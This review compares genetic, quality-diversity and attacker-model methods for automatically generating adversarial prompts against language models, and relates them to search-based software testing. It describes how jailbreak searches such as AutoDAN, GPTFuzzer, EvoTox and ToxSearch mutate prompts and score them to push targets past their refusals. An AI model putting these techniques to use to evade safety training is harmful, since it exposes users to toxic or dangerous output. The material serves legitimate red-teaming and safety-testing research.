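# Search-Based Test Generation for Adversarial Prompts: Genetic, Quality-Diversity and Attacker-Model Methods Compared

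## What is automated adversarial prompting, and how is it like software testing?

Automated adversarial prompting uses programs to write inputs that make a language model produce output its developers want to prevent, such as insults, private data or help with a crime. It is a form of red teaming. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, use that term for probing a model for harmful outputs, by hand or by machine, and then updating the model to avoid them.

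In a single round, a tester picks a goal, which is a behaviour that the target (the language model under test) should not show. A person or a program writes a prompt meant to cause that behaviour, and the target responds. A judge then decides whether the response counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a trained classifier or another language model, and for some goals a few lines of code are enough. For example, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a function that looks for a social security number in the output.

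Most goals in this field are unpleasant, but the steps are the same for a harmless one. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that recommend places to drivers, including an industrial system from BMW. Suppose the goal is to make such an assistant recommend a restaurant rated below the driver's requested minimum. The prompt is the driver's request, the target is the assistant, and the judge only has to compare the restaurant's rating with that minimum.

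Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, automated a round of adversarial testing by having one language model generate test questions, passing each question to the target, and using a classifier to flag offensive replies. The simplest version ends there, but many methods also use the judge's scores on one batch of prompts to shape the next, which makes the process a search.

### Why developers automate it, and what they do with the results

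Red teaming by hand is expensive, and a few people can end up writing most of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks, but about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the total. Perez and colleagues instead generated half a million questions from a one-line prompt. Questions generated this way are cheap, so a low hit rate matters little. Only 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply from the target, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, but that still came to 18,444 failures.

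The machine-written questions could not fully replace human ones. Perez and colleagues compared them with a collection of human attacks, in which 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, against at most 19% for the automated methods. They took this difference as a sign that human and automated attacks are concentrated on different failures.

Testing every possible prompt is impractical. Sorokin and colleagues calculate that eight prompt features with five possible values each give more than 390,000 combinations, which would take over 20 days to test at five seconds each. Eight features also describe real prompts only crudely. McMinn's *Search-based Software Test Data Generation* (2004) makes much the same case for using search to test ordinary programs, because nobody can enumerate the inputs of a program of reasonable size and random inputs are unlikely to exercise its deeper features.

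Developers use the successful prompts to measure risk and to train the next model. OpenAI does both with GPT-Red, an attacker model (a language model that writes adversarial prompts). Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it mainly to find prompt injections, which are untrusted instructions that a model follows against the wishes of its developer or user. They may be planted in a web page or an e-mail, for example. The researchers ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. In a separate test, GPT-Red made new attacks on the finished model, and its average success rate across attempts stayed below 4%.

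Manual red teaming can supply another kind of training data. At each turn, Ganguli and colleagues showed the crowdworker two responses, asked which was more harmful, and used the answers to train a model that scores harmlessness. The attacks themselves can also be reused. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning selected successful attacks into reproducible regression tests, which developers rerun on every new version to check that old faults have not returned.

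### Goals and success rates

Researchers mostly take their goals from published lists. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. An attack must make the target reproduce a string exactly or try to carry out an instruction. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them involving images, in seven categories, including cybercrime, copyright violation and misinformation.

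A run over such a list usually produces an attack success rate, a term used for two different measures. Mazeika and colleagues compute the percentage of prompts written for a behaviour that succeed in eliciting it, which is a share of attacks. In one of their experiments, Wallace and colleagues compute the percentage of test scenarios in which at least one attack works, which is a share of goals. With ten goals, ten prompts for each and one success per goal, the share of attacks is 10% and the share of goals is 100%. Extra attempts at the same goals can raise the share of goals but never lower it, so that percentage means little without the number of attempts.

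### Three families of method

Genetic search starts with a few drivers' requests, scores each one by how far the recommended restaurant's rating falls below the rating asked for, and makes new requests by altering and combining the highest-scoring ones. Over many rounds, the requests should shift towards wordings that the assistant handles badly.

Quality-diversity search also alters and scores requests, but it keeps the best one found for each combination of chosen features, such as the type of cuisine and the driver's tone. It stores these requests in an archive with one cell per combination, so it can keep both a polite request for Italian food and a curt one for German food, even if one scores much higher.

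An attacker model receives the goal in words and writes the requests, often revising them based on the assistant's answers. Developers can prompt an existing model to do this or train one by rewarding it each time the assistant recommends a restaurant below the minimum.

The families of methods overlap in practice because a genetic search needs a way to reword prompts, and a language model is the obvious tool.

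### Population, selection, crossover and mutation

Quality-diversity search borrows much of its vocabulary from genetic search. In McMinn's account, a genetic algorithm works on a population, which is a set of candidate solutions held at the same time. Each candidate has a fitness, the score that the search is designed to raise. Selection picks parents, favouring candidates with higher fitness. Crossover, or recombination, exchanges parts between two parents to make offspring, and mutation changes a candidate at random. The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. Favouring the best candidates too heavily lets their descendants take over the population early, while favouring them too little leaves the search with little direction.

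Sorokin and colleagues illustrate the operators with restaurant requests, which they represent as lists of features. One parent is a request for an Italian restaurant rated 4, and the other is for a German bar rated 5. Crossover on the cuisine swaps the two cuisines, giving a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5. Mutation might turn the first parent into a French bakery rated 4. A language model writes each list out as a sentence only after these operations.

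Without such a list, crossover is awkward because swapping halves between two sentences seldom produces sentences that make sense. Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025), in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, leave it out for roughly this reason. Their program, EvoTox, keeps a single prompt, has a language model reword it in several ways, and carries the best-scoring version forward. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, use a language model for both mutation and crossover, since it can merge two prompts into one readable text.

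### The correspondence with software testing

Automated adversarial prompting closely resembles search-based software testing, in which a tester defines a fitness function for test inputs and so turns the search for useful ones into an optimisation problem. Sorokin and colleagues apply this definition to language models almost unchanged. Their version has four parts: the application under test, the space of possible inputs, a fitness function and an oracle. With coverage added as an aim, the two fields correspond as follows.

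| Software testing | Red teaming | Restaurant example |
|---|---|---|
| Program under test | Target | The in-car assistant |
| Test input | Prompt | A driver's request |
| Test oracle | Judge | A check of the restaurant's rating against the minimum |
| Coverage goal | Risk category | A type of request that the tests ought to include |
| Fitness | Judge's score | How far the rating falls below the minimum |

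A test oracle decides whether a program has behaved acceptably. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define it as a function from a record of what the tester did and observed to true or false, or, in a probabilistic version, to a number between 0 and 1. A red-teaming classifier produces something close to the probabilistic version, which is why one component can fill two rows of the table. EvoTox sends each response to Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector, which returns a score between 0 and 1 in each of six categories. The search uses the average or maximum of those scores as its fitness, and the tester uses the same scores to judge how toxic the responses became.

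In ordinary software testing, testers can also compute fitness from what happens inside the program. Branch distance, for example, measures how close an input came to sending the program down a chosen path. A judge's score measures only the model's output.

The idea of test coverage applies to red teaming, but only partly. A tester of ordinary code can list every branch in the program and check which ones the tests have exercised. Red teamers use a list of risks instead. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this a formal constraint: the search may return only a limited number of prompts, which together must expose a weakness in every threat category. Many variants of one attack would raise the number of discoveries without meeting this constraint. Unlike a program's branches, though, the categories are drawn up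 by people, so a set of prompts that covers every category may still miss a risk that nobody listed. Similarly, Perez and colleagues treat a run without failures as evidence of low risk only for the kind of test cases in that run.

### Where the correspondence weakens

A language model usually draws each word, or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next try. If a prompt has probability p of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A prompt that works 5% of the time will work at least once in eight tries about 34% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues took advantage of this by showing their crowdworkers two responses per turn, which gave each attempt two chances. Mazeika and colleagues remove the randomness by assuming that the target model always picks the most likely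 next word. Experiments then require less computation and are repeatable, but they don't show how the model behaves for users with different settings.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, measured the effect with 100 harmful prompts while varying the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. The average success rate on a single try barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more spread out. A search compares individual prompts, so judging each by one response makes its fitness score noisy. The search can discard a good prompt after an unlucky response, or build several generations on one that succeeded by luck.

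The target's internals are also often inaccessible. Corbo and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, which need the model's architecture and weights, from grey-box attacks, which use internal information such as the probabilities of individual words, and black-box attacks, which use none of this. Outsiders can use only black-box attacks on most commercial models. OpenAI has the weights of its own models, but it still restricts GPT-Red to a limited number of queries to imitate a realistic attacker. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red often sees word probabilities too. Software testing techniques that rely on reading the code can't be applied directly here.

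Barr and colleagues compare real test oracles with an imaginary one, the ground truth, that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if it accepts only acceptable outputs, and complete if it accepts all of them. In adversarial prompting the oracle is the judge, which is unsound if it misses a harmful response and incomplete if it flags a harmless one. Neither error is likely in the restaurant example, where the check compares two ratings. Harm has no such number, and Chouldechova and colleagues describe the judge as an often highly imperfect stand-in for the criterion that testers care about. Moving the judge's threshold only trades one error for the other. Perez and colleagues point out that a classifier with a lower threshold for harm will miss fewer failures but report more false ones.

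## How does search-based testing find test inputs, and what makes it stall?

A judge that returns only pass or fail can be a poor guide for a search, even if it never makes a mistake. All failed prompts get the same score, so if a target refuses every prompt in a batch, the search can't rank them. Software testers met this problem long ago in ordinary programs, where they can read the code to work out why the score stops changing.

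### Branch distance and the flag problem

A program might receive a 32-bit integer, x, and run a block of code only if x equals 42. This condition has two branches, one for when it holds and one for when it doesn't. A test covers a branch if it makes the program take that branch. Random inputs are unlikely to cover the branch that runs the block, because only one of the roughly four billion possible values works.

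A search can do much better with branch distance, an estimate of how close a condition came to holding. Here the distance is |x − 42|. Albunian, Fraser and Sudholt (2020) use the same condition in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in Unit Test Generation*, where an input of 0 has a distance of 42 and an input of 40 has a distance of 2. Suppose mutation adds or subtracts a power of two, and the search keeps a change only if it shortens the distance. Starting from 0, the search could add 32 (leaving a distance of 10), then 8 (leaving 2), then 2 to reach 42. Many mutations will increase the distance, but from any wrong value at least one will reduce it.

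A small rewrite of the program removes this slope. Suppose the programmer stores the result of the comparison in a true-or-false variable, called a flag, and the condition checks the flag instead. The program behaves as before, but the branch distance now has only two possible values.

| x | Distance if the condition compares x with 42 | Distance if the condition checks a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 1 |
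| 32 | 10 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 |
| 42 | 0 | 0 |

All the wrong values of x now lie on a plateau, where neighbouring candidates have equal fitness. Li and Fraser (2011), in *Bytecode Testability Transformation*, note that a search on a plateau degrades to random search. Vogl, Schweikl and Fraser (2021), in *Encoding the Certainty of Boolean Variables to Improve the Guidance*, give a more realistic example, in which a condition calls a method that checks whether a list is empty. The method returns false for both a list with one entry and a list with ten, even though the first is closer to empty.

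Flags can also appear where the programmer wrote none. Li and Fraser explain that when compiled Java code compares two decimal numbers, it first produces −1, 0 or 1 and then compares that result with zero. The result doesn't show how far apart the two numbers were.

### Approach level, and why testers normalise

Code is often nested inside several conditions. Suppose the block runs only if y equals 7 and x equals 42, and the program checks y first. An input with the wrong y never reaches the check on x, so changing x has no effect on the score.

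Testers therefore add a second distance, the approach level. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (Neelofar, Smith-Miles and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the number of conditions controlling access to the goal that the run has not yet reached. In the example, it is 1 if y is wrong and 0 if y is right. The tester then measures the branch distance at the condition where the run went the wrong way. According to Saarland University's lecture handout *Test Data Generation*, using approach level alone produces plateaus, and using branch distance alone produces local optima, which are candidates better than all their neighbours but not the best overall.

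Adding the approach level to the raw branch distance can rank inputs wrongly. An input with y = 10 has an approach level of 1 and a branch distance of 3, for a total of 4. An input with y = 7 and x = 5000 has an approach level of 0 and a branch distance of 4958. The first input ranks better because its total is lower, although the second has already passed the outer condition.

Normalising prevents this by mapping the branch distance into the range from 0 to 1, so it can never outweigh a whole step of approach level. With the function d/(d + 1), the two totals become 1.75 and 0.9998, which is the right order. The function also changes fastest when d is small, so it separates inputs best when they are close to the goal. *It Really Does Matter How You Normalise the Branch Distance* (Arcuri, 2013) found several flaws in the function researchers usually used and proposed a simpler replacement.

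These scores are distances, which a search minimizes. A formula such as 1/(1 + d) converts a distance d into a fitness to maximize. It gives 1 when the condition holds and approaches 0 as d grows.

### Measuring a landscape with a random walk

A fitness landscape consists of the candidates, the moves between them and the fitness of each. Its shape depends on the moves as much as the fitness scores, because mutation determines which candidates are neighbours. A landscape is rugged if neighbours have very different fitness and there are many local optima. It is neutral if neighbours often have the same fitness. A landscape can be both, with long stretches of equal fitness broken by sudden jumps.

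Since nobody can map every possible test, researchers sample the landscape with a random walk. They start from a random test, mutate it over and over, and record the fitness at each step, accepting every change whether or not it helps. Suppose a short walk gives these ten values:

0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3

Replacing each change with its sign gives nine symbols: 0 0 0 + 0 − 0 0 0. Six common measures use either the values or the symbols.

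| Measure | Calculation | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | Correlation between each value and the next | 0.42 |
| Neutrality distance | Length of the opening run of equal values, as a share of the walk | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Neutrality volume | Number of runs of equal values, as a share of the walk | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Information content | Entropy of adjacent symbols that differ | 0.58 |
| Partial information content | Symbols left after deleting zeros and repeats, as a share of all symbols | 2/9 = 0.22 |
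| Density-basin information | Entropy of adjacent symbols that match | 0.32 |

Entropy here is the sum of −P log P over the kinds of pair, where P is each kind's share of all adjacent pairs. The nine symbols form eight adjacent pairs. Four are unequal pairs, each of a different kind, so information content is −4 × (1/8) log₆(1/8), or 0.58. The base is 6 because there are six possible kinds of unequal pair. The other four pairs are all two zeros, so density-basin information is −(1/2) log₃(1/2), or 0.32.

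A flat landscape has a high neutrality distance and a low neutrality volume. A rugged one has high information content and high partial information content. Autocorrelation is harder to interpret because a steady slope and a long plateau with a single step can both produce values close to 1.

### Plateaus in Java classes and web services

Albunian and colleagues applied these measures to 331 Java classes, using EvoSuite, a tool that writes tests for single classes. For each class, they ran 30 random walks of 1,000 steps and 30 one-minute runs of a genetic algorithm called MOSA. They grouped the branches by whether the random walk, the genetic algorithm, both or neither covered them in more than half of the runs.

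The replication by Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025), *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, followed much the same procedure on 23 web services totalling about 471,000 lines of code. They used EvoMaster as their tool and replaced the MOSA algorithm with MIO. Each EvoMaster test is a series of requests to a running service, whereas EvoSuite's tests call methods directly. They analysed 7,029 branches, after excluding 2,008 that some test reached but none covered.

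| Covered in most runs by | Neutrality distance, Java classes | Neutrality distance, web services | Information content, Java classes | Information content, web services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Guided search only | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Random walk only | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.005 |

In the hardest group of Java branches, walks went an average of 516 steps before the fitness changed. The web services were flatter still, with a mean neutrality distance of 0.82 and only one of the 23 services below 0.5. The hardest group also contained 63% of the branches, though one service, *languagetool*, supplied about half of all the branches in the analysis and so strongly affects the group averages.

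Some of this flatness arises because a web request runs only the code behind the address it calls, and every branch it misses gets a fitness of 0. In one service with 168 branches, Sahin and colleagues found that each test affected between 12 and 90 of them.

In both studies, guided search succeeded more often on the more rugged branches, even though ruggedness is usually bad for a search because it can get stuck on a local optimum. Success rate correlated with information content at 0.49 for the Java classes and 0.60 for the web services, and with neutrality distance at −0.34 and −0.58, respectively. On landscapes this flat, any variation in fitness may help guide the search.

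But the correlation is partly built in. Fitness changes when a walk covers a branch by luck, so a branch that is easy to hit by chance can't look completely flat. Albunian and colleagues suspect that their easy branches looked rugged because conditions often flipped between true and false, not because there were slopes that could guide the search.

The studies disagree about density-basin information. The measure's group averages were between 0.87 and 0.96 for the Java classes, but between 0.002 and 0.043 for the web services. Albunian and colleagues read high values as flatness, while Sahin and colleagues read them as ruggedness. The formula favours the second reading, because it gives a completely flat landscape a value of 0. If fitness never changes, every pair is a zero followed by a zero, so that pair's share is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Sahin and colleagues rechecked their code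 and asked for the raw data, but the author who replied no longer had access to it. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out an error in either study. The finding that plateaus dominate doesn't depend on this measure, since the neutrality measures show it in both studies.

### What causes the plateaus

Albunian and colleagues identify three main causes of stalled searches in Java classes. The first is private methods, because a test can't call them directly and the fitness function gives no guidance until another method calls them. The second is code that throws an exception unless it receives carefully prepared objects. Methods containing hard branches threw exceptions in 42% of calls, compared with 8% for methods containing easy branches. The third is Boolean flags.

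Sahin and colleagues attribute the uncovered branches in the web services mostly to flags and null checks (tests of whether an object exists). Their counts support this explanation better for null checks than for flags. Comparisons of an integer with zero, the form that flags usually take in compiled Java, made up 51% of the branches that no run covered and 61% of those that at least one run covered. Null checks made up 36% of the uncovered branches and only 20% of the covered ones. Some of the uncovered null checks may be impossible to cover, because the service filters out missing values before they reach the code that checks for them.

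### Rewriting the program to restore the slope

One remedy for flags is testability transformation. Harman, Hu and colleagues (2004), in *Testability transformation*, define this as a change to a program's source code that helps a test generator produce tests for the original program. The tester runs the search on the changed version, then uses the resulting tests on the original.

Li and Fraser automated the idea for compiled Java code. Their tool records the branch distance at the comparison that sets a flag. It replaces the flag's true or false value with a whole number, positive for true and negative for false, whose size depends on the recorded distance. It then changes each condition that used the flag to check whether the number is above zero. In a simplified version of the example, the variable would hold −10 when x is 32 and −2 when x is 40, and the slope would return. The numbers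 also pass from one method to another, so the search can still use the distance even if the program sets the flag far from where it uses it.

The method worked well on programs built to contain flag problems, but Li and Fraser found fewer such problems in open-source libraries than they had expected. Vogl and colleagues later tested a more refined version on 57 Java classes, with ten minutes per search and 30 repetitions. Average branch coverage rose only from 77% to 78%. The change was statistically significant in 15 classes, and in seven of those coverage fell. The extra bookkeeping slows the program down. In one class without flags, the search executed about 1.6 million statements, compared with 2.2 million in the same time before.

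The rewrite had little effect because flags were too rare. It changed only about one in six branches, far fewer than the landscape studies might suggest. Those studies' category of comparisons with zero also includes ordinary numerical conditions, which may explain part of the difference.

The rewrite helped where it did change the landscape. Vogl and colleagues examined 1,761 branches that the search covered in some runs but not in others. Success rates rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points for the 221 branches whose information content increased, and by only 2.2 points for the 1,208 where it stayed the same. This is stronger evidence that plateaus hinder a search than the correlations in the two earlier studies, because the researchers deliberately changed the landscape, although they sorted the branches after the experiment.

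### Searching for many goals at once

Other remedies leave the program unchanged and alter how the search uses its budget. The simplest approach gives each branch an equal share and its own search. Neelofar and colleagues explain that this wastes effort because some branches need almost none of their share, some need much more, and some are impossible to cover. A tester can't tell in advance which branches fall into each group.

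The whole-suite approach instead evolves entire sets of tests and adds up the distances to all branches to get one fitness score. *Reformulating Branch Coverage as a Many-Objective Optimization Problem* (Panichella, Kifetew and Tonella, 2015) presents MOSA (Many-Objective Sorting Algorithm), which evolves single tests and treats each uncovered branch as a separate objective. The test that comes closest to each uncovered branch gets the top rank, even if it does badly on all the others. Once a test covers a branch, MOSA saves the test in an archive and drops the branch from the objectives.

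A later version, DynaMOSA, also postpones branches that lie inside conditions the search has not yet passed. In the example with y and x, it would not target x = 42 until some test had y = 7. *Automated Test Case Generation as a Many-Objective Optimisation Problem* (Kifetew and Tonella, 2018) reports that DynaMOSA beat MOSA in 19% of classes, with 8% more code coverage on average.

MIO, the Many Independent Objective algorithm, gives each goal its own population. *Many Independent Objective (MIO) Algorithm for Test Suite Generation* (Arcuri, 2019) presents it for large systems with thousands of goals and little time for each. The populations form an archive of up to ten tests per goal, with a layout similar to the cells of MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm. At each step, MIO either creates a random test or picks an uncovered goal and mutates one of its stored tests. It scores the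 new test on every goal, using 1/(1 + d) or a similar formula, and adds it to each population where it is good enough. When a test covers a goal, MIO discards the rest of that goal's population and normally stops drawing tests from it.

The algorithm moves gradually from exploring to refining. In Arcuri's experiments, the chance of creating a random test fell from 50% to zero over the first half of the budget, and the population limit fell from ten tests to one.

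MIO also deals with plateaus by keeping a counter for each goal. The counter rises by one each time the search draws a test from that goal's population and resets to zero whenever the population improves. The search always picks the uncovered goal with the lowest counter, so a goal that has stopped improving gets less and less of the budget, whether it is impossible to cover or just difficult.

Arcuri tested this on artificial problems in which each goal was a hidden number between 0 and 1,000, with a total budget of 1,000 tests. In one version, fitness rose as guesses approached the hidden number from below, but every guess above it had the same moderately good fitness as a guess 100 below it, so a search could easily get stuck above the target. With 30 goals, MIO covered about six, while MOSA, whole-suite search and random search covered almost none. In another version, ten goals were reachable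 and 20 were impossible. MIO covered nearly 80% of the reachable goals, mainly because of its counters, while the other methods covered almost none.

These results somewhat overstate MIO's advantage. Whole-suite search began with about 1,250 tests on average, more than the entire budget, so it was effectively a random search, as Arcuri acknowledges. On three real numerical functions, with a budget of 5,000 tests, the guided methods performed much more similarly. For a program that classifies triangles, MIO covered an average of 38.9 statements and branches, against 37.8 for MOSA and 31.7 for random search.

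Guidance can also mislead a search. When Arcuri replaced the plateau with a slope leading away from the hidden number, both MIO and MOSA did worse than random search on problems with up to ten goals.

Neither algorithm removes plateaus, so a search that reaches one still has to cross it by chance. A varied population improves the odds. In Arcuri's tuning experiments, MOSA did best with roughly 16 to 32 tests in its population on clear slopes, and with 64 or 128 on plateaus. A population of four gave the worst results on both.

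## How do genetic methods generate adversarial prompts?

A genetic search for adversarial prompts follows the same loop as one for ordinary test inputs, except that it has to alter and combine pieces of language:

1. Fill the population with starting prompts, such as questions from a published list of harmful requests.
2. Make new prompts by altering one parent or combining two.
3. Send each new prompt to the target and collect the response.
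4. Turn each response into a fitness score, usually with the judge.
5. Keep the fittest prompts and pick the next parents.
6. Stop if the budget has run out or, in some methods, as soon as a prompt succeeds. Otherwise return to step 2.

The second step is the hardest to carry over from ordinary software. Adding 8 to an integer always gives another integer, but changing a few characters in a sentence often gives nonsense.

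### From random tokens to rewritten sentences

*Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) describes an early method that did not require the adversarial text to make sense. It evolved lists of 20, 40 or 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) and added each list to the end of a harmful request. The first lists were random. Crossover cut two lists at the same point and swapped the ends, and mutation replaced some tokens with random ones. Fitness measured how close the target's reply came in meaning to a stock phrase of agreement. The researchers wanted one list that worked on every request, so they tested each candidate on 50 requests at a time. A run of 100 generations took between 50,000 and 150,000 queries.

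The best endings succeeded on more than 90% of held-out test requests for both Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B. But a reply counted as a success if it began with the stock phrase and contained none of five refusal phrases, regardless of the rest of its content. One sample reply, to a request about poisoning a water supply, turns into advice on baiting crop pests with crushed cucumber. The endings are also gibberish, so a filter can catch them by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model.

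*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) started instead from a human-written jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. A language model reworded this prompt to create a varied population and later mutated the prompts. Crossover swapped whole sentences between prompts. A further stage scored each word by the average fitness of the prompts containing it, then replaced near-synonyms elsewhere with high-scoring words.

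AutoDAN scores each prompt's fitness as the probability that the target model will begin its reply by agreeing. The search can therefore rank prompts even if the target refuses them all, but it needs the target's token probabilities, which makes it a grey-box attack. It can still get stuck in a local optimum, as the version without the word-level stage did.

The researchers added AutoDAN's components one at a time and measured the share of goals on which Llama 2 didn't refuse. The basic genetic search reached 27%, and starting from the human-written jailbreak raised this to 42%. Mutating prompts with a language model instead of swapping synonyms raised it to 56%, and adding the word stage raised it to 61%. A perplexity filter had no effect on AutoDAN's prompts, but it cut a rival token-editing method's success rate from 45% to zero.

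*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts fuzzing, a technique that tests programs with large numbers of randomly altered inputs, to jailbreak prompts. Standard fuzzers edit binary or structured data, and the same edits break sentences, so GPTFuzzer uses ChatGPT to make the changes. It starts with 77 human-written jailbreak templates, each with a slot for the harmful question. ChatGPT then rephrases, shortens or extends a template, merges two, or writes a new one in a similar style. GPTFuzzer adds a new template to the pool only if it succeeds in jailbreaking the target model.

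The judge is a small classifier that outputs only yes or no. It agreed with human labels on 96% of test replies, compared with 71% for matching refusal phrases, so the phrase-based rates above are best treated as rough. Because the judge gives no partial scores, GPTFuzzer depends on choosing the right template to alter next. It favours templates whose descendants have succeeded, but gives less weight to successes far down a line of descent, so that one family doesn't use up the budget. Yu and colleagues report success on more than 90% of questions for both ChatGPT and Llama 2. The Llama 2 result is more impressive, because the human-written templates had already worked on all 100 questions for ChatGPT but on only 54 for Llama 2.

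Using a language model for mutation changes which prompts can be reached in one step, so it changes the fitness landscape as well as the style of the prompts. A reworded prompt can differ from its parent in almost every word and still make the same request. But each mutation requires a call to a model, which may refuse.

### Three systems from software testing

Later systems use language models in more controlled experiments. They include Corbo and colleagues' EvoTox, Sorokin and colleagues' STELLAR, and the system Shelar and Desell (2025) describe in *ToxSearch*. Shelar and Desell later added species, or groups of similar prompts, to their system.

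| | EvoTox | ToxSearch | STELLAR (safety tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A question, as text | A question, as text | A list of eight features |
| Population | One parent, five mutants per step | 100 questions at first, then variable | 20 |
| Operators | Rewording by a language model | Ten mutations and two crossovers | Crossover and mutation of feature values |
| Fitness | Highest of six Perspective scores | Perspective's toxicity score | A language model's score from 0 to 1 |
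| Targets | Four models, 7 to 671 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B | Six models, including GPT-5-Chat |
| Baselines | Random questions, two published lists, jailbreak templates, AutoDAN | None | Random search, four-way combinations, ASTRAL |
| Runs per setting | 100 | 10 | 6 |
| Budget per run | 50 tests | 50 generations | 2 hours |

### One parent and five rewrites

At each step, EvoTox's five rewrites lean towards different kinds of toxicity, such as insults or sexism. The rewrite that gets the most toxic reply becomes the new parent if that reply is at least as toxic as the reply to the old parent. Ten steps use all 50 tests. Racist and homophobic rewrites won most often. On the targets where they did best, each made up around 30% of the winners, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

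Corbo and colleagues used the Vargha–Delaney effect size to compare the highest toxicity score from each run. This is the chance that a random run of one method scores higher than a random run of another, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means no difference. EvoTox's effect size was above 0.9 against every baseline, for all 11 pairings of a target model with a prompt-writing model.

The margin is large, but the comparison favours EvoTox. AutoDAN and the jailbreak templates are designed to make the target comply, not to make it toxic, and AutoDAN had the lowest refusal rate. AutoDAN was also run with synonym swaps, the weaker form of mutation in Liu and colleagues' own experiment. No baseline involves asking a language model for more toxic questions without selecting the best, so the results don't show how much the search adds to simply asking. Scores rise from step to step, but they would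 probably rise with unguided rewrites too, because EvoTox never replaces a parent with a worse prompt.

The human ratings are better evidence that the search finds real toxicity rather than just exploiting quirks of Perspective. Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists rated replies from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Replies averaged 1.6 for the original questions and 4.5 for the evolved versions. In a separate survey, 81 people found the evolved questions slightly less fluent than the originals but more fluent than the jailbreak templates.

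Giving the rewriting model the parent's score made no significant difference, and adding a history of the last five steps made results significantly worse in 10 of the 11 pairings. Corbo and colleagues suspect that the longer context distracts the model. Another variant halves any fitness score above 0.35, roughly the level at which early searches stalled, to push the search away from local optima. When the model was also given the parent's score, this variant seldom changed the typical result, but it produced the highest single score in 6 of the 11 pairings.

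The choice of rewriting model mattered more. An uncensored version of Vicuna did better than having each target rewrite its own test questions, but larger models had no clear advantage. Rewriting questions took 22% to 35% more running time than drawing them from a list. The overhead is modest because the target takes about ten seconds to reply, while the judge takes a tenth of a second.

### Twelve operators and a growing population

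ToxSearch keeps a population of prompts and adds new ones without replacing a whole generation. Early versions had a fixed population size and quickly converged on a single topic without finding toxic replies. The later system lets the population grow. It labels prompts as elite if they score at least 70% of the best score so far, and discards those that score 3% of it or less.

The choice of parents depends on recent progress. The search normally draws one elite and one ordinary prompt at random. If the best score hasn't improved for five generations, it adds a second ordinary prompt to widen the search. If the average score is falling, it adds a second elite prompt instead. It then applies all ten mutations to every parent and both crossovers to every pair. Two parents produce up to 22 new prompts and three produce up to 36, so a run of 50 generations produces at most 1,800. Shelar and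 Desell don't report running times.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, served as both target and prompt writer. The table shows the average results for each operator over ten runs. An attempt is invalid if the model refuses to write the prompt, ignores the instructions or produces something other than a question.

| Operator | Elite prompts, % of attempts | Invalid, % of attempts | Elite prompts, % of valid new prompts | Average change in score |
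|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the ten best prompts | 8.3 | 44.0 | 15.0 | −0.18 |
| Swap in an antonym | 6.3 | 4.8 | 6.8 | −0.06 |
| Swap in a synonym | 5.9 | 12.6 | 7.0 | −0.06 |
| Mask a word and refill it | 5.6 | 28.0 | 8.3 | −0.06 |
| Negate | 4.5 | 18.4 | 5.7 | −0.07 |
| Translate to Hindi and back | 4.4 | 20.1 | 5.5 | −0.08 |
| Add a harmful concept | 4.1 | 39.3 | 6.7 | −0.06 |
| Add typing errors | 3.0 | 53.6 | 6.4 | −0.07 |
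| Paraphrase | 3.0 | 40.2 | 5.1 | −0.07 |
| Change the style | 2.5 | 40.6 | 4.1 | −0.07 |
| Crossover: merge two prompts' ideas | 2.1 | 55.7 | 4.6 | −0.06 |
| Crossover: join similar sentences | 2.0 | 0.0 | 8.7 | −0.06 |

With every operator, new prompts scored lower on average than their parents. But for most operators the scores varied by about twice the average drop, so some new prompts still improved on their parents, and the search needs only a few good prompts.

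Shelar and Desell conclude that small word-level edits are the most dependable operators, and that testers should imitate the best prompts only sparingly because the results are erratic. Their data support the first conclusion better than the second. Antonym and synonym swaps waste few attempts. But imitation produced the most elite prompts per attempt, even counting its many failures, and its score changes varied less than those of any other mutation. Its average drop in score looks large partly because the researchers measured it against the best of the ten prompts shown, a harder standard than the parent's own score.

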